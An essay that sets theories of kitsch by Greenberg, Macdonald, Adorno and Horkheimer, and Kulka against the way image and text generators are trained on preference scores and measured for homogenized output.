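# Theories of kitsch and AI generators trained on broad approval

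## Kitsch and training on preference scores: the background

Kitsch is work that many people like immediately and that critics judge worthless or false. Garden gnomes, cuckoo clocks and paintings of kittens are common examples. Critics and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what is wrong with such things, and a few have denied that anything is. Companies that build image and text generators have begun to train them on scores that summarise how much people like an output. This training pushes a generator toward whatever many raters like, which seems like a way to produce kitsch. Whether it does depends on what kitsch is and on how the training changes the pictures and prose.

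### A word from the Munich art trade

Painters and dealers in Munich used the word "kitsch" between about 1860 and 1880 for cheap artistic stuff, as Ortlieb and Carbon explain in *Kitsch and Perception* (2018). The earliest written example they give is a satirical poem from 1884, in which the critic Max Bernstein mocked a painting at the Munich Art Society's annual show.

Nobody has settled where the painters got the word "kitsch". Ferdinand Avenarius, who ran an arts magazine and claimed to have witnessed the word's origin, traced it in 1920 to English and American tourists asking street artists for a cheap "sketch". Ortlieb and Carbon think this improbable because a German mispronouncing "sketch" would not end up saying "kitsch", and the word already existed in dialect. They lean towards a Swabian noun for scrap wood and crude wooden objects, which had a matching verb for peddling. Brayshaw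 (2021), in *Oskar Schlemmer's Kitsch (1922)*, lists other candidates, including a south-western verb for smoothing mud on a street.

Avenarius may have been wrong about the tourists, but Brayshaw also quotes his more useful remark that artists consider a picture kitsch if it appeals broadly to popular taste and sells easily. Broad approval was already part of what artists meant when they used the word as an insult.

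The art historian Gustav Pazaurek opened a museum of kitsch in Stuttgart in 1909, hoping to teach Germans better taste. He collected souvenir ashtrays, spoons and Christmas tree ornaments, and his book on kitsch includes a photograph of a porcelain beer mug shaped like Bismarck's head. The museum was popular, and other German cities copied its exhibits. By the end of the 1920s the word had spread to many other languages, and in 1939 the American critic Clement Greenberg set kitsch against the avant-garde in a famous essay. The distinction has since become less clear. Tate's *Kitsch*, the British museum's short entry on the word, uses as its illustration *Winter Bears* (1988) by Jeff Koons, an artist who has built a successful career making kitsch for galleries.

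Kitsch is different from art that is merely bad, such as a student's botched portrait that nobody wants to hang. Schmalzried (2024) points out in *The Antinomy of Kitsch* that plenty of bad art is not kitsch and that some kitsch is technically excellent. Critics who call a picture kitsch are therefore not usually complaining about the drawing. They may object, as the philosopher Tomas Kulka does in *Kitsch and Art*, that the picture shows something touching which everyone recognises at once and adds little to what they already associate with it. Other critics object to different features.

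Camp is harder to separate from kitsch, since the same object can be both. In *Notes On "Camp"*, Sontag (1964) described camp as a love of artifice and exaggeration, partly a quality of objects and partly a way of looking at them. She considered pure camp naive, meaning that the maker is serious, the seriousness fails, and the viewer enjoys the excess. Her example is an Art Nouveau craftsman who earnestly makes a lamp with a snake coiled around it. She thought that things that are merely bad are often too unambitious to be camp. She also allowed that many camp objects, though not all, are bad art or kitsch from a "serious" point of view.

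Kitsch and camp differ in practice mostly in the attitude of the audience. Someone who buys a porcelain kitten because it is sweet enjoys it as kitsch, while someone who buys it because it is preposterously sweet is closer to camp. Schmalzried draws the same parallel between Sontag's camp and the ironic enjoyment of kitsch. Sontag thought of camp as the private code of small urban cliques, whereas kitsch needs a large audience. A five-star rating doesn't show whether the buyer enjoyed the object sincerely or ironically.

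Theories of kitsch start from the facts that a great many people like it and that trained critics despise it, though both facts need some qualification. Writers on kitsch have often imagined its public as naive people who mistake it for art. Schmalzried doubts this, because people call kitsch a guilty pleasure, and they would hardly feel guilty about something they took for a masterpiece. Direct evidence about why people like kitsch is also thin, since experimental psychologists of art have mostly ignored it, as Ortlieb and Carbon complain. Nor has the contempt ever been unanimous. In a 1922 manuscript translated by Brayshaw, the Bauhaus artist Oskar Schlemmer called the "true" kitsch of circuses and market fairs beautiful. A theory still has to account for both the liking and the contempt, whereas calling the public ignorant or critics snobs explains one by dismissing the other.

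### How approval enters a generator

A generator starts as a base model. A text base model has learned to continue documents, and an image base model has usually learned to turn random noise into a picture that fits a caption. Developers use people's approval to shape the generator at several points, first when they choose which pictures it learns from.

To select training images, developers use an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is without using the prompt. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that scored highly enough on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Filtering for looks is still normal. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that both interprets and generates images. Its developers used another model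 to score every picture from 0 to 100 on composition, colour and lighting, and artistic expression. They discarded pictures with missing or illegible text and pictures that matched their captions poorly, then kept the top 70 per cent of the rest by aesthetic score. Roughly 45 per cent of two large photograph collections passed all three filters.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model to imitate a smaller set of chosen examples. Choosing these examples again involves taste. For *SeFi-Image* (2026), another image generator, the set contained about 650,000 images, each of which had to have strong aesthetic quality, a clear composition and a well-defined subject.

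Up to this point the model has only imitated things that somebody liked. The later stages use judgements of outputs, which raters supply either as marks on a scale or as choices between two outputs for the same prompt. Choices avoid the problem that one person's seven is another person's five. They give an order and no number, however, so developers need a way to turn many choices into a preference score, a number that summarises how much raters like an output. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians. If outputs A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), then

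P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 gives it 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives it 88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities.

Developers then use the formula to infer scores from choices. If three out of four raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The formula has no term for who is choosing or how strongly they feel, so the difference is 1.1 whether the three loved A or only slightly preferred it, and whether the fourth was indifferent or disgusted.

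Developers cannot collect human choices for every picture a generator might produce, so they fit a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict the preference score of a new output. They adjust it until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) uses HPSv2, a reward model for images, in tuning image generators. HPSv2's makers started from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and trained it further on pairs of images that people had ranked.

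Preference tuning changes the generator itself. With reinforcement learning, the generator produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the generator can end up producing odd outputs that score well but that nobody likes.

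Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an output's score is now a multiple of the difference between its log-probability under the model being trained and its log-probability under the frozen copy.

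*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes the full pipeline for an image generator that Tencent built for its app WeChat. The team cut about 5 billion raw images to 0.6 billion using filters that included checks for resolution, blur, duplicates and safety. They trained an aesthetic scorer on pairwise judgements and used its scores to help select data. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran reinforcement learning with four rewards: fit to the prompt, aesthetics, correct lettering and visual naturalness. The aesthetic reward comes from a model that compares two images for the same prompt on composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall appeal. The team gave this reward extra weight for portrait prompts.

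Two details complicate the idea that the generator was trained simply for popularity. The pairwise judgements behind the aesthetic scorer came from humans "or" models, so some of the approval may not have come directly from people. The naturalness reward penalises plastic textures and implausibly uniform lighting, so the team was also training against some of the recognisable gloss of AI pictures.

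Text generators go through similar stages, but without the aesthetic predictor. Olmo 3 is convenient to study because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) follow it from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to a last round of reinforcement learning. That round rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. It has little to do with what people like, so a change that appears only in that round is weak evidence about training on preference scores.

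### Measuring sameness

Style homogenization means that outputs become more alike, within one model or across several. Researchers test for it within a model by giving that model the same prompt many times and comparing the samples, and across models by giving several models the same prompt and comparing the results. The two tests can give different results. If one generator always painted the same lighthouse and another always painted the same horse, outputs would be homogenized within each model but not across the two. If both always painted the same lighthouse, outputs would be homogenized across models too.

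Comparing two outputs usually means turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar outputs get similar lists. The simplest summary of a set of outputs is the average similarity over all pairs, but this average can miss differences in diversity. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) try to fix this by adapting a measure from ecology. Besides counting the species in a wood, ecologists compute an effective number of species, which is lower when one species dominates. The Vendi score is the effective number of distinct outputs in a set. It ranges from 1, when all the outputs are the same, to the size of the set, when none are alike.

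The calculation for n samples starts with an n-by-n table of similarities, where each sample's similarity to itself is 1. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues gives n non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so they behave like shares of the sample. The score is the exponential of the entropy of those shares, exp(−Σ λ log λ).

Friedman and Dieng use a toy rule that makes this easy to follow: two pictures have similarity 1 if they share both shape and colour, 0.5 if they share one of these, and 0 if they share neither. Applied to sets of four pictures, the rule gives these results:

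| Four pictures | Average similarity of pairs | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four red circles | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two red circles, two blue squares | 0.33 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | 0.33 | ½, ¼, ¼, 0 | 2.83 |
| Four with no shape or colour in common | 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

One of the two sets in the middle consists of two pictures printed twice, and the other of four different pictures. They have the same average similarity but different effective numbers.

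The score still depends on the similarity rule. Under a rule that compared only colour, the score for the set of four different pictures would drop from 2.83 to 2. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, explains that the score also depends on sample size, which is its upper limit. An effective number of 3 is therefore high for four samples and low for sixteen. A high score doesn't show that the samples are good, since sixteen unrelated pieces of nonsense would score very well. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

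The choice of rule matters a great deal for writing, because variety in wording and variety in content can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For wording, they compared the number of distinct word sequences with the number expected by chance. For content, they took the average distance between embeddings of the outputs. On story prompts, the wording measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished version that reasons before answering, while the content measure fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of distinct stories, computed from the same embeddings, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The finished model told fewer distinct stories in more varied words, so anyone who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that training had made it more inventive. But its stories were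 still logically distinct by a further measure, which tests whether one output contradicts or follows from another.

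## Greenberg's view: kitsch supplies art's effects ready-made

In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch*, Greenberg (1939) asked how one society could produce both a poem by T. S. Eliot and a Tin Pan Alley song, the commercial pop of the day. He was a 29-year-old Marxist writing for Partisan Review, a New York magazine that wanted a socialist revolution and detested Stalin. His answer mixes a theory of how commercial culture arose with a verdict on its worth, though a reader could accept the theory and reject the verdict.

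### A commodity for a new public

According to Greenberg, most people who could read before the industrial revolution also had the leisure and comfort to cultivate their taste, while country people had a folk culture. Then peasants moved to the cities and learned to read for their work. They lost their taste for folk culture and discovered a new capacity for boredom, but they had neither the time nor the comfort to learn to enjoy what educated people enjoyed. They still wanted some sort of culture, and businesses made it for them. Greenberg called the product kitsch. He applied the term to nearly all commercial entertainment, and his examples include magazine covers, advertisements, pulp fiction, comics, tap dancing and Hollywood films.

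These businesses needed a mature artistic tradition to borrow from. They took its devices, tricks, themes and rules of thumb, made them into a system and discarded the rest. Greenberg believed that only the avant-garde, painters such as Picasso and Braque and writers such as Joyce, still moved art forward. Commercial artists waited until an avant-garde innovation had aged a little and then watered it down into a new "twist".

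This is why he could write that kitsch "changes according to style, but remains always the same". Suppose an illustrator in the 1930s borrowed the flat, angular shapes of Cubism for an advertisement. The advertisement would look new, but readers would recognise the smart woman with her cocktail as quickly as ever. Greenberg compared this sort of variation with what he called Alexandrianism, a condition in which artists settle every large question by precedent and mechanically vary the same themes in a hundred works. Roman sculpture was one of his examples.

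Machine production made the kitsch business grow. Investors had put in a lot of capital and needed a return, so producers had to keep their markets and find new ones. The profits also tempted serious writers. Greenberg considered John Steinbeck a borderline case, and he described *The New Yorker* as high-class kitsch for the luxury trade. He conceded that the industry sometimes produced something good, but only by accident.

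By 1939 Greenberg thought that kitsch was becoming the first universal culture. He believed people in China, South America and Polynesia had come to prefer magazine covers and calendar girls to their native art. He accepted that low prices and Western prestige explained some of this, but a printer can reproduce a Rembrandt as cheaply as a calendar girl, and Rembrandt did not sell nearly as well abroad. He concluded that the difference had to come partly from the pictures themselves. Greenberg gives no sales figures, so the worldwide preference is his impression of the market.

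### Picasso, Repin and the peasant

Greenberg was partly answering the critic Dwight Macdonald, who had written about Soviet cinema in the same magazine earlier that year. Macdonald had contrasted the enormous success of the realist painter Ilya Repin's 1936 Moscow retrospective with the empty halls of the city's museum of modern Western art, as Shabanov recounts in *Ilya Repin*, a review of a later retrospective. Macdonald asked why ignorant peasants should prefer Repin to Picasso, when Picasso's abstraction was at least as close to their own folk art. He concluded that the Soviet state had conditioned them to prefer Repin.

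Greenberg had two pieces of evidence against this. State schools in the West, when they mentioned art at all, taught respect for the old masters, yet people hung pictures by Maxfield Parrish, a popular illustrator of glowing, dreamlike scenes, in their homes. And around 1925, when the Soviet regime was encouraging experimental film, Russian audiences still preferred Hollywood. The Russian case is stronger because the government was actively promoting the alternative. But both cases concern only what governments and schools teach, so they don't rule out the influence of advertising or long habit, and Greenberg says that the kitsch industry's sales apparatus puts pressure on every member of society.

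To show what conditioning doesn't explain, Greenberg imagines a Russian peasant choosing freely between two paintings. The first is a Picasso in which lines, colours and spaces represent a woman. Greenberg accepts, for the sake of argument, that its technique reminds the peasant of his village's icons and that he is drawn to the familiar. He even lets the peasant dimly sense some of what connoisseurs find in Picasso. The second is a battle scene by Repin. The peasant recognises things in it just as he does outside pictures, and such realism seems miraculous to him. The picture also tells a story, and its sunset, exploding shells and running men make it more dramatic than ordinary life. The peasant wants only the Repin. Greenberg adds that Repin is lucky the peasant has never seen a *Saturday Evening Post* cover by Norman Rockwell.

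In Greenberg's example, the peasant prefers Repin's painting to Picasso's, even though Picasso's technique is more familiar to him. He prefers the Repin because he can identify its subject without effort and also gets drama and a story.

Greenberg thinks the peasant and the connoisseur both want to recognise, to marvel and to sympathise. The connoisseur first takes in an impression of the Picasso's shapes and colours, then reflects on it, and only after that arrives at recognition, wonder and sympathy, which he has to project into the painting himself. Repin has already painted them in, and so, in Greenberg's word, "predigests" art for the spectator. When Greenberg writes "Where Picasso paints cause, Repin paints effect", the cause is an arrangement that can produce a response in a viewer who works at it, and the effect is the outcome of that response.

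Greenberg applies the same idea to verse. He sarcastically calls Eddie Guest, who wrote homely rhymes for newspapers, "more poetic" than Eliot or Shakespeare, because Guest puts the feeling people expect from a poem straight onto the page. In a footnote, Greenberg blames the Romantics for showing the way, since he thinks Keats wrote mainly about poetry's effect on himself.

Greenberg thinks that if the state told the peasant he should have chosen Picasso, and explained why, the lesson could work in principle. But learning to enjoy Picasso takes a lot of training, and a man who works hard all day has no energy for it, so he will go back to Repin when he feels like looking at pictures. Greenberg therefore accepts that conditioning shapes taste, but thinks that people can enjoy Repin without the conditioning they need to enjoy Picasso. His remedy was socialism, which he expected to give ordinary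 people the necessary leisure.

Greenberg thought the dictators of the 1930s promoted kitsch because it was an inexpensive way to flatter their subjects and easy to fill with propaganda. Mussolini favoured the Futurists for years before he decided that popular taste was more useful to him. Sakai (2026), in *Clement Greenberg and the Politics of the Avant-Garde in His Early Writings*, argues that Greenberg was attacking kitsch's role in political deception more than popular culture in general. His circle thought they were living in an age of false slogans, and his description of kitsch as "faked sensations" fits that complaint. This would explain why the essay is so angry, but Greenberg also lists tap dancing as kitsch, which suggests that he objected to more than deception.

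### Producing for a measured audience

Macdonald came to accept much of Greenberg's view. In *A Theory of Mass Culture* (1953), he quoted the passage on predigested art and added a rule modelled on Gresham's law, which holds that bad money drives good money out of circulation. He argued that easy works drive out difficult ones because more people understand and enjoy the easy ones. He held that kitsch sells because it is accessible, and that the same accessibility prevents it from being good.

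Greenberg had said little about how producers find out what people enjoy. Macdonald thought that a popular form is good only at the beginning, before the formula hardens and the "audience-reaction analysts" move in. For example, he found Disney's early Mickey Mouse cartoons inventive but *Snow White* heavy-handed and sentimental. He also compared Hollywood producers with survey researchers, because both accept without argument whatever the statistical majority likes. Macdonald wrote that a film magnate may despise his public but is terrified if box-office returns drop by ten per cent.

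In a later essay, *Masscult and Midcult* (1960), Macdonald turned Greenberg's idea of predigestion into what he called the built-in reaction, in which the work already includes the spectator's response. The laugh track of a television comedy is a crude example. Macdonald also pointed out that standardised goods are easier to consume because people know what is coming, as when they expect the hero of a Western to win the final gunfight. A passage quoted in Biblioklept's *The Cranky Brilliance of Dwight Macdonald* (2014) lists the essential qualities of mass culture as "the formula, the built-in reaction, the lack of any standard except popularity".

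His most useful example is the *New Yorker* short story, which he describes as smooth, casual and in a minor key. He says the editors established this genre through years of patient selection, much as a gardener develops a new kind of rose. Would-be contributors then sent in so many lifeless imitations that the editors began to beg them not to follow the formula so closely. Developers who filter training pictures by aesthetic score also shape a style by selection, without having to describe it to anyone.

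Macdonald no longer blamed the state for popular taste and instead described mass culture as a "reciprocating engine". Producers sell people trivial and comfortable things, people brought up on such things demand more of them, and nobody can say which started it. By 1960 he was blunter, writing that the public "gets this and so wants it". Greenberg's examples from schools and Soviet cinema could not rule out this influence of habit. If Macdonald was right, measuring what people like partly measures what producers have already given them.

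In *The Culture Industry*, Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer (1944), two German philosophers in American exile, put more of the blame on producers. They deny that film and radio companies simply satisfy wishes that people already had. They admit that the public favours the system, but call this attitude "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Companies plot consumers as statistics on research charts, divide them by income into red, green and blue areas, and offer each group its own grade of product. Yet the products all turn out to be alike. Adorno and Horkheimer say the difference between Chrysler's range and General Motors' is basically an illusion, and they think the same of the film studios Warner Brothers and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer.

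Macdonald described a culture that gives everybody the same mixture. He called it "homogenised", after the process that spreads cream evenly through milk. His example was *Life* magazine, which rich and poor both read, and which printed a serious account of atomic theory in the same issue as a story about Rita Hayworth's love life. Adorno and Horkheimer, by contrast, described companies that sell each income group its own version of a standard product, though those versions could all follow the same formula.

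Adorno and Horkheimer also explain more precisely than Greenberg how something can change and stay the same. In their account, the overall plan of a film hardly varies, and the details are ready-made parts that writers can slot in anywhere, such as the hero's brief disgrace or the spoilt heiress's rugged suitor. Filmgoers know from the start who will be rewarded or punished. Listeners can guess from a hit song's opening what follows, and they feel flattered when it arrives. Producers constantly need new effects, but these must fit the old pattern. Even when Orson Welles breaks the rules, he only confirms them, because the industry treats his offences as calculated exceptions.

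The Welles example exposes a weakness in the theory. If both conventional and unconventional films support it, no film could count against it. A fair test would have to specify in advance which features are surface and which are pattern, then measure both. Karouzos and colleagues did something close to this with Olmo 3's stories. They measured wording and content separately, and found more varied wording in fewer distinct stories.

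### Whether ease is a fault

Greenberg's causal claim is that producers who depend on quick and wide approval will favour works that people can enjoy without training. They will take their methods from existing art and change the style more readily than the effects. This claim does not require contempt for the audience. Researchers can look for the pattern in generators, which developers train on raters' approval instead of sales, and can have an aesthetic predictor score a Picasso. Greenberg's history of literacy and leisure does not apply to generators, since a rater's quick click may reflect the rating task more than a hard day's work. But Greenberg also claims that enjoyment reached through reflection is worth more than the same enjoyment reached directly, which no preference score or measure of diversity could show.

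He supports this ranking by arguing that cultivated people have broadly agreed over the ages about which art is good and which is bad. They may now prefer Giotto to Raphael, but they still accept that Raphael was one of the best painters of his time, and they admire Hokusai, as earlier Japanese did. Hokusai is an awkward example because he owes much of his fame to woodblock prints that publishers sold cheaply to townspeople.

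The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu explained the agreement differently in *Distinction* (1979). In French surveys from the 1960s, he found that taste followed education and social background. Manual workers were more likely to choose Strauss's *Blue Danube*, while university teachers and artists were more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. When asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, working-class respondents favoured sunsets and first communions, whereas highly educated people were more likely to see beauty in a photograph of cabbages or tree bark. Bourdieu concluded that a taste for difficult form and a contempt for easy pleasure mark people out as having had the schooling and financial security to acquire them. On this account, cultivated people agree because they had similar upbringings.

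Greenberg could have accepted much of this. He says himself that high culture has always belonged to the powerful, and in his example the peasant doesn't come to appreciate Picasso because he is overworked. Greenberg would only have to deny that a taste's origin determines its worth. People also need schooling to appreciate a mathematical proof, and the proof is no worse for that. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because mathematicians have an agreed way to check a proof and connoisseurs have no equivalent for a Picasso. If Bourdieu is even half right, connoisseurs' agreement is weak evidence for Greenberg's ranking. Researchers who use experts' ratings to judge the quality of generated pictures face the same difficulty.

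Noël Carroll, an American philosopher of art, objected to the ranking itself in *A Philosophy of Mass Art* (1998). He agrees that makers of mass art choose structures that large, untrained audiences can grasp almost immediately, but he denies that this is a defect. Carroll thinks Greenberg mistook the aims of modernist art for the aims of all art, when only some artists aim at difficulty. He also denies that accessible works make people passive, since someone watching a thriller guesses at motives, anticipates what will happen next and judges the characters. One of Macdonald's own examples supports Carroll. Macdonald counted Dickens as a real artist even though Dickens was more popular than the commercial adventure writer G. A. Henty.

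A defender of Greenberg can reply that he was objecting to built-in responses, and that a work can be easy to follow without having them. A Chaplin film might be clear and still leave people unsure whether to laugh or feel sorry. This is a better criterion than difficulty, but applying it would mean judging films and songs one at a time, and many that Greenberg classed as kitsch would no longer qualify. Macdonald did make such exceptions, for the films of Chaplin and D. W. Griffith among others. Even so, a writer in The New Republic complains that Macdonald's demanding standards made him a great critic but a poor analyst of the culture.

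In a postscript dated 1972, Greenberg admitted that Repin had never painted a battle scene and that the picture he had attributed to Repin was someone else's. Shabanov thinks the nearest thing in Repin's work is *The Zaporozhye Cossacks Writing a Mocking Letter to the Turkish Sultan* (1891), which he considers a fairly good example of predigested storytelling but not typical of Repin. Repin also painted *They Did Not Expect Him*, which brought the suppressed subject of political prisoners before the public. The mistake does little to weaken Greenberg's causal claim, because any dramatic, realistic battle picture would serve in the peasant's story, but it does more to undermine his condemnation of Repin, whose work he barely knew.

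Greenberg later rejected the essay's definition of kitsch as well, according to an editor's headnote to his text, and came to see middlebrow taste as the real threat to high art. Macdonald made a similar shift in 1960, when he gave the name Midcult to work that has all the qualities of mass culture but covers them with a "cultural figleaf". By then, both men would have worried more about a generator that produced tasteful imitations of museum paintings than about one that produced pictures of kittens.

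## Kulka's view: kitsch is recognised at once and adds nothing

Greenberg had explained kitsch mainly by its makers and its market. Tomas Kulka, a philosopher who has taught in Tel Aviv and Prague, thinks the trouble lies in the pictures themselves. In *Umění a kýč* (2014), the expanded Czech edition of *Kitsch and Art*, he explains that he wants a definition someone could apply by looking at a picture. He points out that a sociologist who records which classes like kitsch still needs some way to identify it. If museums filled up with garden gnomes and shoppers took home prints of Giotto, nobody could describe the change without saying how the gnomes differ from the Giottos.

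### Advice to a painter

Kulka imagines a competent painter who has to produce some kitsch but has never seen any. He works out what to tell the painter, and the advice becomes his definition:

1. The picture shows something that people generally find beautiful or that carries a strong emotional charge.
2. Viewers can identify the subject instantly and without effort.
3. The picture does not substantially enrich their associations with the subject.

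To make kitsch, the painter should therefore choose a crying child or a palm beach at sunset and avoid factory chimneys. The child should be pretty and cry quietly, because the picture has to appeal to parental feelings without upsetting anyone. The painter would need some ingenuity to paint a fluffy kitten wearing a ribbon without producing kitsch. A clumsy painting of an ordinary chair is just a bad painting, and Kulka thinks no amount of effort would turn it into kitsch.

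The child in a kitsch painting is what moves viewers, so they have to recognise it at once, and anything that slows recognition weakens the effect. Kulka imagines a kitten painted in the style of Duchamp's *Nude Descending a Staircase*, split into so many overlapping views that it has twenty-seven legs, a picture that would not sell. The subject can still be recognisable without being accurate. Children in kitsch paintings have enormous eyes and tears three to five times the size of real ones.

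Kitsch depends on the painter following conventions that viewers are used to, and these change. When the Impressionists exhibited in the 1870s, the *Figaro* critic Albert Wolff protested that trees are not violet and compared a Renoir nude to rotting flesh. Kulka thinks nobody could have painted Impressionist kitsch then, but that it is easy now. This would explain why Greenberg's commercial artists let an avant-garde style age before using it, since it is no use to them until people can read it without effort.

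Plenty of great art also has a charming subject that anyone can recognise. Kulka mentions the Venus de Milo and Manet's *A Bar at the Folies-Bergère*, in which a pretty barmaid stands behind a counter. Following the art historian James Ackerman, he says that the bottles, lamps and reflections in the Manet lose their everyday character, so that someone who knows the painting may find the world outside it more beautiful. A painter can achieve something similar by modest means, such as an unusual angle, but a kitsch painter should not try. Kulka suggests imagining a label with the words "crying child" on it. If a painting of a crying child is kitsch, the label will call up much the same associations.

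Kulka considers each condition necessary because a painter who ignores one produces something else, such as a dull picture of a chair, a Cubist kitten or possibly a painting like a Manet. He considers them sufficient together because a painter who followed all the advice would produce kitsch. The claim that they are sufficient is easier to doubt. A passport photograph of a pretty toddler shows a charming subject that anyone can recognise and adds nothing to what people already associate with toddlers, yet hardly anyone would call it kitsch. Kulka allows that all his conditions come in degrees, so he could call the photograph a weak case, but it seems to meet them rather well. It lacks any aim of moving people, which his conditions do not mention.

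### What would be lost if the picture were different

The definition is meant only to identify kitsch, so Kulka still has to explain what is wrong with kitsch. He rejects the obvious answer, that it is badly painted, because most of us could not paint a convincing puppy. He then tries unity, complexity and intensity, the qualities by which the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley judged works of art, but kitsch does not lack these enough to explain why it is bad. By Beardsley's standards, a typical kitten picture might be better than Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*. The kitten picture has a tidy composition and colours that go together, while critics who revere the Picasso concede that its drawing is hasty, its colours clash and its composition is confused.

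To solve this problem, Kulka first separates artistic value from aesthetic value. A work's artistic value depends on what its innovations offer other artists, and *Les Demoiselles* has a great deal of it because it opened the way to Cubism. A work's aesthetic value depends on how well it holds together. Kitsch offers no new style, which counts against its artistic value. To show that kitsch also fails aesthetically, Kulka needs a more precise account of Beardsley's qualities, which he had already proposed in *Art and Science* (1989).

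He asks what would happen if someone altered the work. By an alteration he means a change that leaves its "basic perceptual Gestalt" intact, so that people still see the same work with something different about it. Suppose that *a* of the possible alterations would damage the work, *b* would improve it and *c* would make no aesthetic difference. Then

value = (a − b) × (a + b + c) × (a + b) / (c + 1)

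Of the possible alterations to a work, a would damage it, b would improve it and c would make no difference. Unity is a − b, which is high when almost any change would do harm. Complexity is a + b + c, the total number of possible alterations. Intensity is (a + b)/(c + 1), which shrinks as more of the alterations make no difference. The work's value is the product of the three. If a painting has ten possible alterations, of which eight would damage it, one would improve it and one would make no difference, its value is 7 × 10 × 4.5, or 315. If two would damage it and eight would make no difference, the value falls to about 4.4.

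Kulka offers the formula as a reconstruction of how people's judgements fit together, and does not expect critics to calculate anything. He counts only alterations that might plausibly have been improvements, because nobody learns that Canaletto was a good painter by imagining Venice under a green sky. He recalls an evening when a musicologist praised a phrase in Beethoven's Piano Sonata No. 7 and some of the audience, Kulka included, could not hear what was so good about it. The musicologist convinced the audience by playing four or five alternatives in Beethoven's manner, all of which were worse.

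If no change would damage or improve an object, *a* and *b* are both zero. Kulka leaves the value undefined in this case because he thinks the object is not functioning as art. According to Avital and Dolanská (2019), in *From Tomas Kulka on Kitsch and Art*, he places kitsch here. The painter could turn the kitten's head or swap the blue ribbon for a pink one without making the picture better or worse. A bad painting is different because someone could still improve it. Kulka concludes that kitsch is a category outside art rather than the lowest grade of it.

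It is hard to believe that every alteration of a kitsch picture is neutral. If the painter gave the kitten a squint, buyers would notice, and Kulka himself says that convincing kitsch takes skill. He could reply that the squint spoils the kitten's appeal but not its aesthetic quality. But he would then be assuming that the appeal isn't aesthetic, which the test was supposed to help establish. It seems more plausible that a great many reasonable changes, though not all, would leave a kitsch picture just as good. By Kulka's formula, kitsch would then be art of low intensity, and he would lose his sharp boundary between kitsch and art.

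Avital and Dolanská raise a different difficulty. An alteration has to preserve the basic form of the work, but people can see more than one form in the same picture. Their example is a portrait of an aristocrat in front of his estate. If a painter replaced the landscape with velvet curtains, most people would say it was the same picture with a new background. Someone who saw it as a landscape with a man in front of it would disagree. Counting alterations is also awkward, because there is no obvious limit to the changes a critic could think of. *Seeking the pattern of aesthetic value in a work of art* proposes a version that uses percentages.

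### Vases, waltzes and Madonnas

Kulka says that people seldom call an abstract painting kitsch, even if they think it is bad, because shapes and colours on their own don't evoke a definite emotion. This explanation works better for paintings than for decoration. Ryynänen, in *Kitsch Happens*, observes that people now connect kitsch with fake luxury and with materials and colours such as porcelain, pink and gold. A pink vase with gold trim has no subject to recognise. A defender of Kulka could say that gold stands for wealth and that everyone sees this immediately. The vase would then fit the definition, but "subject" would mean any familiar association, and much plain tableware might also qualify.

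Music without words has the same problem. Kulka discusses music and literature, but describes those chapters as notes for specialists to build on. *In the Mood for Kitsch?* (Ortlieb, 2024) lists musical and literary kitsch among the varieties that still need study. In a sentimental waltz, the nearest thing to a subject is probably a mood that listeners recognise within a few bars.

Ryynänen also mentions that classical music lovers are irritated when advertisers use Mozart to sell cars and chocolate. He thinks the music can then acquire a trace of kitsch that people notice in the concert hall, even though the notes are the same. Kulka can accommodate some of this, because he accepts that whether a work enriches our associations depends on what we already know. Overuse could therefore stop a piece from enriching them. But then identifying kitsch would require knowing the audience as well as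 the work, which makes Kulka's definition closer to a sociologist's than he had hoped.

Religious images show how much a subject's emotional charge depends on the audience. Kulka counts plastic baby Jesuses as Catholic kitsch, and he doubts that an Israeli picture of Hasidic Jews dancing at the Western Wall would sell in Tehran. Max Ernst's painting of the Virgin Mary spanking the infant Jesus, which Ortlieb and Carbon discuss, illustrates his definition well. The subject is highly charged, and Ernst paints it realistically enough for anyone to recognise, but the painting is not kitsch because it upsets what viewers associate with the Madonna.

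A traditional icon is a harder case. The painter follows an established model and is not meant to be original, and believers recognise the saint at once. If "adds nothing" means that the artist repeats a convention, icons would be kitsch, which is surely wrong. Kulka would have to say that an icon deepens a believer's associations with the saint through prayer and long familiarity. That may be true, but a believer could say the same of the plastic baby Jesus.

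### Being kitsch and being kitschy

Many people think Klimt's *The Kiss* is kitsch but don't doubt that it is art. On Kulka's view, they must be wrong about one or the other. People believe that kitsch and art exclude each other, but also that some art is kitsch, which Schmalzried calls the antinomy of kitsch. She thinks both beliefs contain some truth, and that the contradiction comes from using the word "kitsch" for both a category and a property.

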